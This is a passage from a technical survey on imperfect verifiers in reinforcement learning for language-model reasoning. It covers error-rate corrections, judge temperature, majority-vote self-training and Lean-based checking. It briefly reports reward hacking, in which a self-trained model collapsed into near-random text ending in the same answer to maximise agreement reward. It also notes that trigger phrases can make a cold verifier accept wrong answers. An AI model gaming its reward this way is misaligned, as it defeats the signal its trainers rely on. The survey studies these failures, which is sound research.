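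Dr. GRPO has no divisor, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J if the error rates are the same for all questions. This gives the scores more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It can help, but a larger step or a smaller penalty might help as much. In one experiment with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it, compared with 65.7% when trained on perfect scores. Removing the effect of noise can't explain why the corrected run beat the noise-free run, but a better balance between scores and penalty could.

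The corrected divisor can also fail in small groups. With the error rates above, the only accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 4.9 instead of 2.65, even though it is quite likely to be a false positive. If the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.1, the estimated variance for the same group is negative. The method then uses a small positive minimum instead, so the size of the advantage depends on how that arbitrary minimum is set.

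The error rates are also hard to estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them on 20% of the training questions, using wrong answers made by altering numbers in correct ones. These may not resemble the model's own mistakes. They also used one pair of rates for all questions. When a question has a wrong answer key, the update already goes in the wrong direction, and dividing by an overall J of 0.7 makes it larger. This may be why a method of this kind didn't close the gap in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

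*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections from a similar model of verifier errors. One requires only the false negative rate, which suits answer checkers because their errors are mostly false negatives. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts advantages according to how evenly the group is split between accepted and rejected answers. This adjustment targets right answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

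### Errors that a whole group shares

Most of these corrections assume that errors on different answers are independent. Xin (2026) tested this assumption in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to mathematics questions. Answers to the same question tend to take the same form, so a checker that mishandles fractions may reject several correct answers in a group. Xin estimated an average correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By the formula used earlier for correlated judges, eight answers count as only 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones.

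The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher overall correlation, 0.66. Xin acknowledges that some of this correlation may reflect question difficulty, because answers to a hard question tend to fail together even if the checker's errors are independent. The estimate also relies on the checkers' verdicts and the answer keys, without separate labels of which answers were actually correct.

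A high correlation between errors is less of a problem for group scoring than you might expect from the figure of 1.7. If all eight answers are right, an error shared by all of them lowers their scores by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes it. The group then causes no update, just as it would with a perfect verifier. With a correlation of 0.53, the error variance left after subtracting the mean is 47% of what independent errors at the same rate would leave.

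Shared errors do harm in groups that contain both accepted and rejected answers. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. If three answers in a group give 12/36, one gives 1/3 and four are wrong, the update favours the 1/3 answer and penalises the other three right answers along with the wrong ones. A model can learn to reduce fractions this way, as Egashira and colleagues' models learned to avoid a rejected format. But if every right answer in the group gives 12/36, the checker rejects the whole group and the model learns nothing from having solved the problem.

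Xin argues that adding more verifiers to a majority vote can't help, because the correlation is within the group, not among the verifiers. That seems too strong, since a checker that handles fractions correctly would remove the shared rejection. In Xin's own comparison with human labels, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of checker. On small plain numbers, exact text matching was right 76% of the time and numerical comparison 99%. On square roots, numerical comparison was less accurate than a checker that compared cleaned-up text.

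## Judging at a lower temperature than generating

A judge model samples its output just as the generator does, so its verdict on the same answer can change from one call to the next. Chojecki proposes running the judge "cold", at a much lower temperature than the generator. This makes the judge's sampling less random than the generator's, even when the same model is used for both.

### Why the generator has to vary

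At temperature zero, a generator would give the same answer all eight times in a group, and identical answers cause no update. Suppose the model at temperature 1 gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, and the choice depends on a single token. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. The right answer's share falls to 16% at T = 0.5 and to 0.02% at T = 0.1. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one right answer falls from 94% to 74% and then to 0.2%.

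Too high a temperature does harm because it affects every token. If each of 500 tokens has a 0.1% chance of ruining a solution, 39% of solutions go wrong this way. If a higher temperature doubles that chance, 63% do. The updater must also compute probabilities at the sampling temperature, since the policy-gradient formula assumes that the answers were sampled from the same distribution it differentiates.

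A judge doesn't need the variety a generator does. If it gives two different yes-or-no verdicts on one answer, one of them must be wrong. Yet *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers mostly use judge temperatures of 0.1 or 1.0, largely out of habit.

### What cooling does to a verdict

Suppose a judge gives its verdict as a single token, and the model computes the numbers a for "accept" and r for "reject". The probability of accepting is

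p(accept) = exp(a/T) / [exp(a/T) + exp(r/T)]

Lowering the judge's temperature makes the more likely verdict even more likely, but never changes which verdict that is. The table shows a judge that, at a temperature of 1, accepts one particular right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 55% of the time.

| Judge's temperature | Accepts the right answer | Accepts the wrong answer | Difference |
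|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A moderately lower temperature widens the gap between the two answers, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, removes it. Greedy decoding would have separated the two perfectly if the judge had accepted the wrong answer 45% of the time. But if the judge had accepted the wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45%, greedy decoding would have got both verdicts wrong every time.

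Averaging many verdicts at a temperature of 1 preserves the difference between 0.60 and 0.55, but it would take about 780 calls per answer for the gap to be twice its standard error. Reading the probability of "accept" directly from the model's output gives the same information in one call. A majority vote over many calls doesn't help, because it would accept both answers, as greedy decoding does.

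Lowering the verifier's temperature can also make a trigger phrase more dangerous, because a trigger has to work reliably to ruin training. A phrase that gets wrong answers accepted 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would get them accepted 98% of the time at 0.1.

### How much noise a cold judge removes

Chojecki assumes that the noise variance of each role is proportional to the square of its temperature:

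σ_V² / σ_G² ≈ (T_V / T_G)²

With the generator at temperature 1 and the judge at 0.1, the verifier variance is a hundredth of the generator variance. In the worked example of the variance inequality, that would raise the largest safe step from 0.22 to 0.40, almost the value for a perfect oracle. A model judging itself is supposed to get past the hallucination barrier this way. Chojecki presents the formula as a simple illustration and "not as a theorem about real networks".

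The formula fits at least one set of numerical scores fairly well. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored each of 30 responses five times at three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 1.01 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. If variance grows with the square of temperature, the last two values should be 0.51 and 0. The average of the five scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the responses' true levels at all three temperatures, but the responses came from only three well-separated levels, which made them easy to rank.

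The formula is less accurate for yes-or-no verdicts. A verdict with probability p has variance p(1 − p). For the right answer in the table, the variance is 0.24 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it is 0.21, but the formula predicts 0.06.

A more serious problem is that cooling a yes-or-no judge can remove verifier noise without making the update less noisy. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average squared score depends only on the share of answers the judge accepts. For the earlier judge, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, and a model that is right 60% of the time, the average squared score after subtracting the baseline was 0.250, of which 0.132 came from random verdicts. If a colder judge has the same error rates but repeats each error on every call, the 0.132 becomes part of the differences among answers, and the total is still 0.250. In the variance inequality, σ_V² falls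 but σ_G² rises by the same amount.

Averaging many verdicts per answer does remove the 0.132. Cooling a yes-or-no judge helps only if it also makes the verdicts more accurate.

### Consistency improves more than accuracy

Li and colleagues tested judges at temperatures of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, running each setting ten times. The judges compared pairs of responses, with or without a reference answer, or scored each response separately. The table shows results for judges that wrote a brief explanation before each verdict, on pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings. Consistency is the share of consecutive runs that gave the same verdict.

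| Judge | Temperature | Agreement with people | Consistency | Unreadable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.01 | 59% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1 | 59% | 90% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.01 | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| gemma-3-27b | 1 | 56% | 96% | 0% |
| gemma-3-27b | 3 | 55% | 86% | 7% |

Raising the judges' temperature from 0.01 to 1 changed agreement by at most two points across all the MT-Bench settings. On harder exam questions, where GPT-5.4 supplied the reference verdicts, agreement fell by up to six points. Consistency is more sensitive to temperature, especially when the judges score each response separately. When the two judges in the table scored this way without giving an explanation, their consistency fell from 95% and 98% at 0.01 to 87% for both at 1.

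Accuracy probably changes so little because the verdicts that vary are mostly close calls, where the judge's preferred verdict is not much more reliable than the alternative. Some inconsistency also does not come from sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured contradictions in judges' preferences, both within pairs of responses and across whole rankings. For two Qwen3 judges, neither kind changed much between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9.

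Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied such close calls in more detail. Two OpenAI judges compared a pair of good responses on each of 29 tasks, 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one.

| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
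| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Most of the flips occurred in about half the tasks. At a temperature of 1, the average flip rate was 2.9% on 14 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs was needed to match it 95% of the time. On the 15 less stable tasks, even 90% agreement required 15 runs.

These figures may overstate how many repeats training needs. The judges rated both sets of responses above 9 out of 10 on average, so the responses were often close in quality. Right and wrong answers to a mathematics question should be easier to tell apart. A verdict that matches the majority of 50 runs is stable, but it can still be wrong.

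### One cold verdict or several warm ones

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, compared a single sampled verdict, the majority of three sampled verdicts, and a verdict with sampling turned off. Three judges decided whether summaries were consistent with their source documents. The researchers reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, and equals (1 + J)/2.

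| Judge | One sampled verdict | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but the loss was no larger than the usual variation between runs. Removing the randomness didn't raise J, but taking a majority vote over three verdicts did. Neither they nor Li and colleagues nor Yagubyan trained a generator on the verdicts in these experiments, so the effect on training has to be inferred. If only J changes, the majority vote would enlarge the average update by 4% to 25%, using three times the judging compute.

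In the single-token example, greedy decoding and a majority of many calls gave the same verdict. They can differ when a judge reasons before giving its verdict, because greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning. Suppose a judge can start on one of three lines of reasoning. The first has probability 0.4 and leads it to accept, and the other two have probability 0.3 each and lead it to reject. Greedy decoding takes the first line and accepts, although 60% of sampled verdicts would be rejections. This may be why the majority did better here.

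For judges that give numerical scores, greedy decoding also discards information, because it keeps only the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example of two stories that both have a most likely score of 5. Greedy decoding rates them equally, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, favours the first story by 3.84 to 3.31.

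The average score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored RewardBench responses one at a time without giving explanations, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%, and the average was right on about 70% of these pairs.

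Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's token probabilities, also avoids sampling noise but keeps information that a low-temperature verdict discards. In group scoring, it would give the updater different scores for responses whose most likely scores are equal. However, GRPO would magnify even a tiny difference, including when the responses are ranked in the wrong order. The method also requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide.

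### Repeating a biased judgment

Lowering a judge's temperature or averaging its scores doesn't change what it tends to prefer. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human reference and the strictest scored 189 points below it.

Sunkavalli splits the variance of the scores by source. Differences in overall strictness between judges contributed 4,048, individual judges' leanings on particular essays 3,471, and variation between repeated calls 1,877. If one judge scores a whole group of answers, subtracting the group's mean cancels the judge's strictness but not its leanings on particular answers. Averaging repeated calls could then remove at most 35% of the variance from the last two sources. These figures leave out errors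 common to all 12 judges, because the method measures a judge's leanings only relative to the panel.

Lowering the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated calls, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's sharper estimates had a larger error than the difference between two trained raters.

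### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding can occasionally give different verdicts on the same input, though in theory it shouldn't. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order may depend on which other requests the server is processing. If "accept" and "reject" are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one is chosen. If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, one changed token can change everything after it.

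*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) observed such changes in judges that compared the safety of two responses. It notes that they may be harmless, since a nearly even choice can mean that the responses are equally safe, and recommends averaging repeated runs. Yagubyan also attributes the remaining flips at temperature 0 to the provider's computing. But the experiment randomised the order of the responses between runs, so some of those flips may reflect a preference for whichever response came first.

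Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested the judge in a safety-evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program didn't set a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0, and on borderline items up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. Even when the judge always picked the most likely token, its verdicts still changed on one or two of seven borderline items.

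Some hosted models no longer let users set the temperature. Tamba reports that Anthropic deprecated the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and OpenRouter, which resells access to models, tells its users that Opus 4.7 ignores it. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 still refer to requests that set a temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, users of OpenAI's GPT-5 models quote an error message according to which the models accept only the default of 1. Projects that run their own judge can still choose any temperature, and these include most projects in which a model judges its own answers.

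### Answer order, rubrics and reasoning

A judge that compares answers in pairs should see each pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, but their choices between the answer shown first and the one shown second were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.2 points away.

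If a judge always picks the first answer, showing it each pair in both orders gives each answer one win. This cancels the bias, but the judge then provides no information about which answer is better. Comparing all 28 pairs from a group of eight answers in both orders also takes 56 calls, while scoring each answer separately takes eight and has no order to bias the judge.

The wording of the instructions can also change the verdict. Yagubyan gave the judges two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 cases. Keeping one rubric throughout training makes scores comparable between steps, but any errors its wording causes also persist, and the generator can learn them. Rotating between several wordings might make some of those errors average out.

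Scoring each rubric criterion in a separate call can also help, because when a judge scores several criteria in one call, its overall impression tends to influence all of them. Sunkavalli found that separate calls reduced this effect from a correlation of 0.31 to 0.16.

The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps the judge is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that when judges wrote a brief explanation before scoring, they spread their probability over fewer scores, and the average score was less accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Explanations lowered the MT-Bench accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, from 81.6% to 72.1% when it scored answers one at a time, but raised it from 33.4% to 75.4% when it chose between two answers.

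Those judges date from 2024, before most models were trained to reason at length. On newer models, the amount of reasoning is replacing temperature as the setting a designer controls. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model always reasons before it answers, and an "effort" setting determines how much. Explanations had opposite effects on the same small judge, so a project would need to test effort levels on labelled answers from its own task.

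## The model's own majority vote as the verifier

A project with no answer key and no checking program can still score answers by how often the model gives them. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning, because they train a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Sample 64 answers and extract the final result from each.
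2. Take the most common result as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the answers, and score each 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model with GRPO, and take a new vote the next time the question comes up.

Majority voting only works for answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. All the votes come from one model, so they share even more mistakes than votes from an ensemble of different judges.

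### Wrong labels, mostly right scores

Suppose the model answers the babysitting question ten times and gets 6, 6, 10, 2.4, 5, 7.2, 8, 12, 60 and 600 dollars. The most common answer is 6 but the right one is 10, so the majority vote gives the wrong label.

| Result | Answers | Score from the vote | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven other results | 7 | 0 | 0 |

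If a model gives ten wrong answers to a question and three of them agree, the majority vote makes that shared answer the label. Seven of the ten scores are still correct, because the other wrong answers don't match the label. Zuo and colleagues distinguish label accuracy, the share of questions with a correct label, from reward accuracy, the share of answers with a correct score. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, label accuracy started at 37% and reward accuracy at 92%. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's answers.

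Reward accuracy overstates the vote's quality as a verifier. The untrained model solved 12.9% of these problems, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. In the babysitting example, the vote accepts two of the nine wrong answers and rejects the only right one. Its FPR is 0.22 and its FNR is 1, so J is −0.22 even though 70% of the scores are correct. GRPO gives each accepted 6 an advantage of +2 and every other answer, including the correct 10, −0.5.

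Training can still help overall, because a wrong label does little harm while the model's answers are scattered. If the model has a separate parameter for each possible answer, the average push on the right answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the mean score. For the babysitting question, that is 0.1 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.02. On a question where the right answer is the most common, with a probability of 30%, it is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21. If 37% of questions were like this one and 63% were like the babysitting question, the total gains would be about six times the losses. The model would improve on the babysitting question only if what it learned from the other questions carried over.

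### Voting and training both favour the existing majority

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for a wrong label. The sampled majority may differ by chance from the model's most likely answer, or the most likely answer may be wrong. The table gives the chance of a correct label on a question with two possible answers.

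| Number of votes | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |

More votes reduce sampling error, which helps when the model's most likely answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is the most common. Wang and colleagues note that a wrong majority, like an error shared by several judges, generally can't be identified without outside information.

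Training then increases the majority's share. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse updates with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the current model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, three updates that each reached this optimum would raise a share of 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, though a real update moves only part of the way. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the share converges to 100%, whether or not the answer is right, if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share.

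Reward accuracy on a wrongly labelled question falls as the model's answers converge on the wrong label. If nine of the ten babysitting answers become 6 and the last is 10, the correct answer, all ten scores are wrong. Once all ten answers are 6, the question causes no further updates.

### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained six models separately on each of four benchmarks. The average improvement ranged from 8.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 23.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Qwen model's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where its progress was close to that of the same model trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

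The trained models also did better than a majority vote of the untrained model. On AMC competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. This is possible because each update changes the model that generates the next votes, so improvement on some questions can correct the labels of others.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. A model that does worse on easier problems may be failing to finish its answers or state a clear result. After training on the easiest problems alone, it solved 71.2% of them, and its average answer shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens, under a 3,072-token limit. Majority voting is well suited to correcting unfinished answers,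 since an answer cut off before giving a result doesn't match the label. The Qwen2.5-Math models may also have seen MATH-500 during earlier training.

The benefit seems to depend on how good the model is at the start. Wang and colleagues trained five models on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows their own method, which updates more cautiously when the vote is close.

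| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Cautious updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5 | collapsed | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | 76.1 | 77.2 |

Ordinary majority-vote training harmed the three models that started below 55% and helped the two that started above it. But wrong majorities can't fully explain the losses, because the cautious method improved all five models without any outside information. That method also uses a different training objective and replays earlier unanimous answers, so we can't tell which change prevented the losses.

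### Collapse in longer runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied the same kind of reward under the name Self-Rewarded Training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on recent AIME and AMC competitions. When trained on either 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, the model reached roughly the same peak accuracy as it did when trained with known answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did with known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy with known answers, and then fell steeply.

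During the fall, the model's self-assigned reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. The theorem from He and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that each question keeps its original majority answer. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, which is already a form of outside checking.

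He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of answers per question. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward from the vote kept rising.

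In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 DAPO problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems. After 600 steps, the model's output probabilities had changed about half as much with 32 problems as with 512. This may be why training directly on a small test works better than training on a large collection.

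Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved even when the model trained on 32 problems chosen because its initial majority answer was wrong. Other Qwen models made similar gains with random rewards, so an early rise in accuracy isn't good evidence that the labels are right.

The starting model also affects when collapse occurs. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, reward accuracy fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps across seven models. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training with known answers, so a short run without labels could help in choosing which model to train.

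### Problems lost behind a rising average

Average accuracy can hide declines on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how often three models answered each problem correctly during majority-vote training. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems they classed as degraded or newly learned.

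| Model | Degraded | Newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Yet Llama's overall accuracy on the benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, mostly because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. If "degraded" meant that a problem went from solved to unsolved, accuracy could not have ended above about 46%. Either many of the losses were partial or the figures come from different points in training.

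On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues found that the majority answer to a problem changes often at first, then settles before accuracy visibly drops. Developers can monitor how often the majority answer changes without knowing the correct answers.

The method uses this signal to reduce the reward when the majority is unstable, give a small reward to common minority answers, and skip some updates once a contested vote has settled. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than with ordinary majority-vote training. But the signal can't distinguish a settled vote that is right from one that is wrong.

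### Checking the majority answer in Lean

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority vote only to propose an answer. A language-model pipeline translates the question and the majority answer into Lean and tries to prove the resulting statement. If the proof succeeds, answers that match the majority score 1 and the others score 0. The system checks only one answer per group of eight.

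If Lean doesn't confirm the majority answer, that answer may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. Scoring every answer 0 would cause no update. Chen and colleagues instead compare the minority answers with one another. Suppose four answers are 6, two are 10, one is 8 and one is 12, and Lean doesn't confirm 6. After GRPO's normalisation, each 10 gets an advantage of about +1.5, the 8 and the 12 get −1.4, and each 6 gets −0.04. The update therefore favours the runner-up and barely affects the majority answer. This helps if the runner-up is right but reinforces an error if the majority answer was right.

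Three models were trained on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine benchmarks, including some for code and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean check, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Lean check, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
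| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Known answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

On these averages, JURY-RL matches training with known answers, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.8% on AIME 2024 with JURY-RL and 18.3% with known answers. The third row is puzzling because if the majority answer earns 1 whether or not Lean confirms it, the scores are the same as in an ordinary majority vote, yet the results are up to 7.3 points lower. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement of false consensus, but both methods reinforce it equally. The difference more likely reflects chance variation in when a run collapses. JURY-RL's lead over the ordinary vote is only 0.9 to 2.8 points, so confirming it would take repeated runs.

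The check is also less reliable than Lean itself. Of the answers the pipeline accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. The errors come from steps before the proof check, such as translation.

### Weighted votes and purchased labels

An outside verifier can improve a vote even if most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Liao and colleagues that gives answers more weight in the vote when a tool-based verifier supports them. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were right, but the weighted vote outperformed an ordinary vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard answers made results worse.

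A tool with low precision can still give a useful signal when right answers are rare. Suppose 10% of answers are right, and the tool accepts 60% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. Only 31% of accepted answers are right, but J is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. If each accepted answer counts as three votes and each rejected answer as one, right answers have an average weight of 2.2 and wrong ones 1.3, so three right answers slightly outweigh five identical wrong ones on average. Discarding every rejected answer would remove 40% of the right ones, and sometimes every right answer in a group.

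A project can also pay people to label some of the questions. Gupta and Joshi cite *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected the problems, but not when they were selected at random. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions. At that rate, labelling a random 20% would leave about 21% of all questions with wrong labels, because most of the labels would confirm a vote that was already right. Labelling only questions the majority got wrong would leave about 6%. In practice the result will fall between the two, because the vote doesn't show which majorities are wrong.

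### Training the model to check its own majority

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to detect wrong majorities without outside information. The model answers a question 32 times. It then judges answers that match the majority, and the question stays in training only if most of its verdicts are positive. The vote also provides the labels for training the model as a judge, with majority answers labelled "correct" and the least common answer labelled "incorrect". When the model rejects an answer, it also practises correcting that answer.

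The judge may learn signs of faulty reasoning from questions where the vote is right and then recognise them in questions where the vote is wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong answers the judge rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%. It still rejected about 5% of right ones, so J rose from about 0.17 to 0.45. Reward accuracy stayed above 90%, whereas with an ordinary vote it fell from about 95% to 80%.

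The model's first-attempt accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with ordinary majority-vote training. Lin and colleagues also tested CoVerRL and found gains of 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. The judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers at the end of training, which rewards it for accepting a wrong majority. The Qwen3 run lasted only 234 steps, too few to show whether the judge prevents collapse or only delays it.

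### How much outside information each method uses

The methods differ most in what they can do when nearly all the model's answers agree on the same wrong result.

| Method | Outside information | Effect on a confident wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Self-Rewarded Training | None | Reinforces it |
| CoVerRL | None | Drops the question if the model recognises the error |
| Tool-weighted vote | A tool's verdicts, mostly wrong when positive | Can overturn it only if enough answers are right |
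| JURY-RL | One Lean check per group | Usually withholds the reward |
| Targeted labels | Correct answers to 20% of problems | Corrects it on the labelled problems |

The experiments used different models, questions and training lengths, so comparing the size of their gains doesn't show which method is better. The Lean pipeline also needs more computation as training continues, because it has to attempt a new proof whenever the majority answer to a question changes, whereas a purchased label stays valid however the model changes.

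## Training a better verifier and what it buys

CoVerRL trained its judge on labels from the model's own vote, and the judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers at the end of training. A verifier can learn more if its training uses information it won't have when it is used, such as a worked solution or an expert's grade. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the generator improves compared with spending the same effort on the generator directly.

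### Learning to judge without the reference

A model often misses the flaw in its own solution but finds it when the prompt also contains a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps, using 2,000 human-labelled answers, half of them correct. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, judged 94.0% of them correctly with a reference answer and 75.8% without one.

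Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this difference to train the same model as a verifier. Their method, self-trained verification (STV), works as follows:

1. The generator answers a training question.
2. The student, which sees only the question and the answer, writes a verdict and an explanation of any errors.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt, assigns probabilities to each next token of the student's text.
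4. The updater moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. A separate reward favours verdicts that agree with the answer key.

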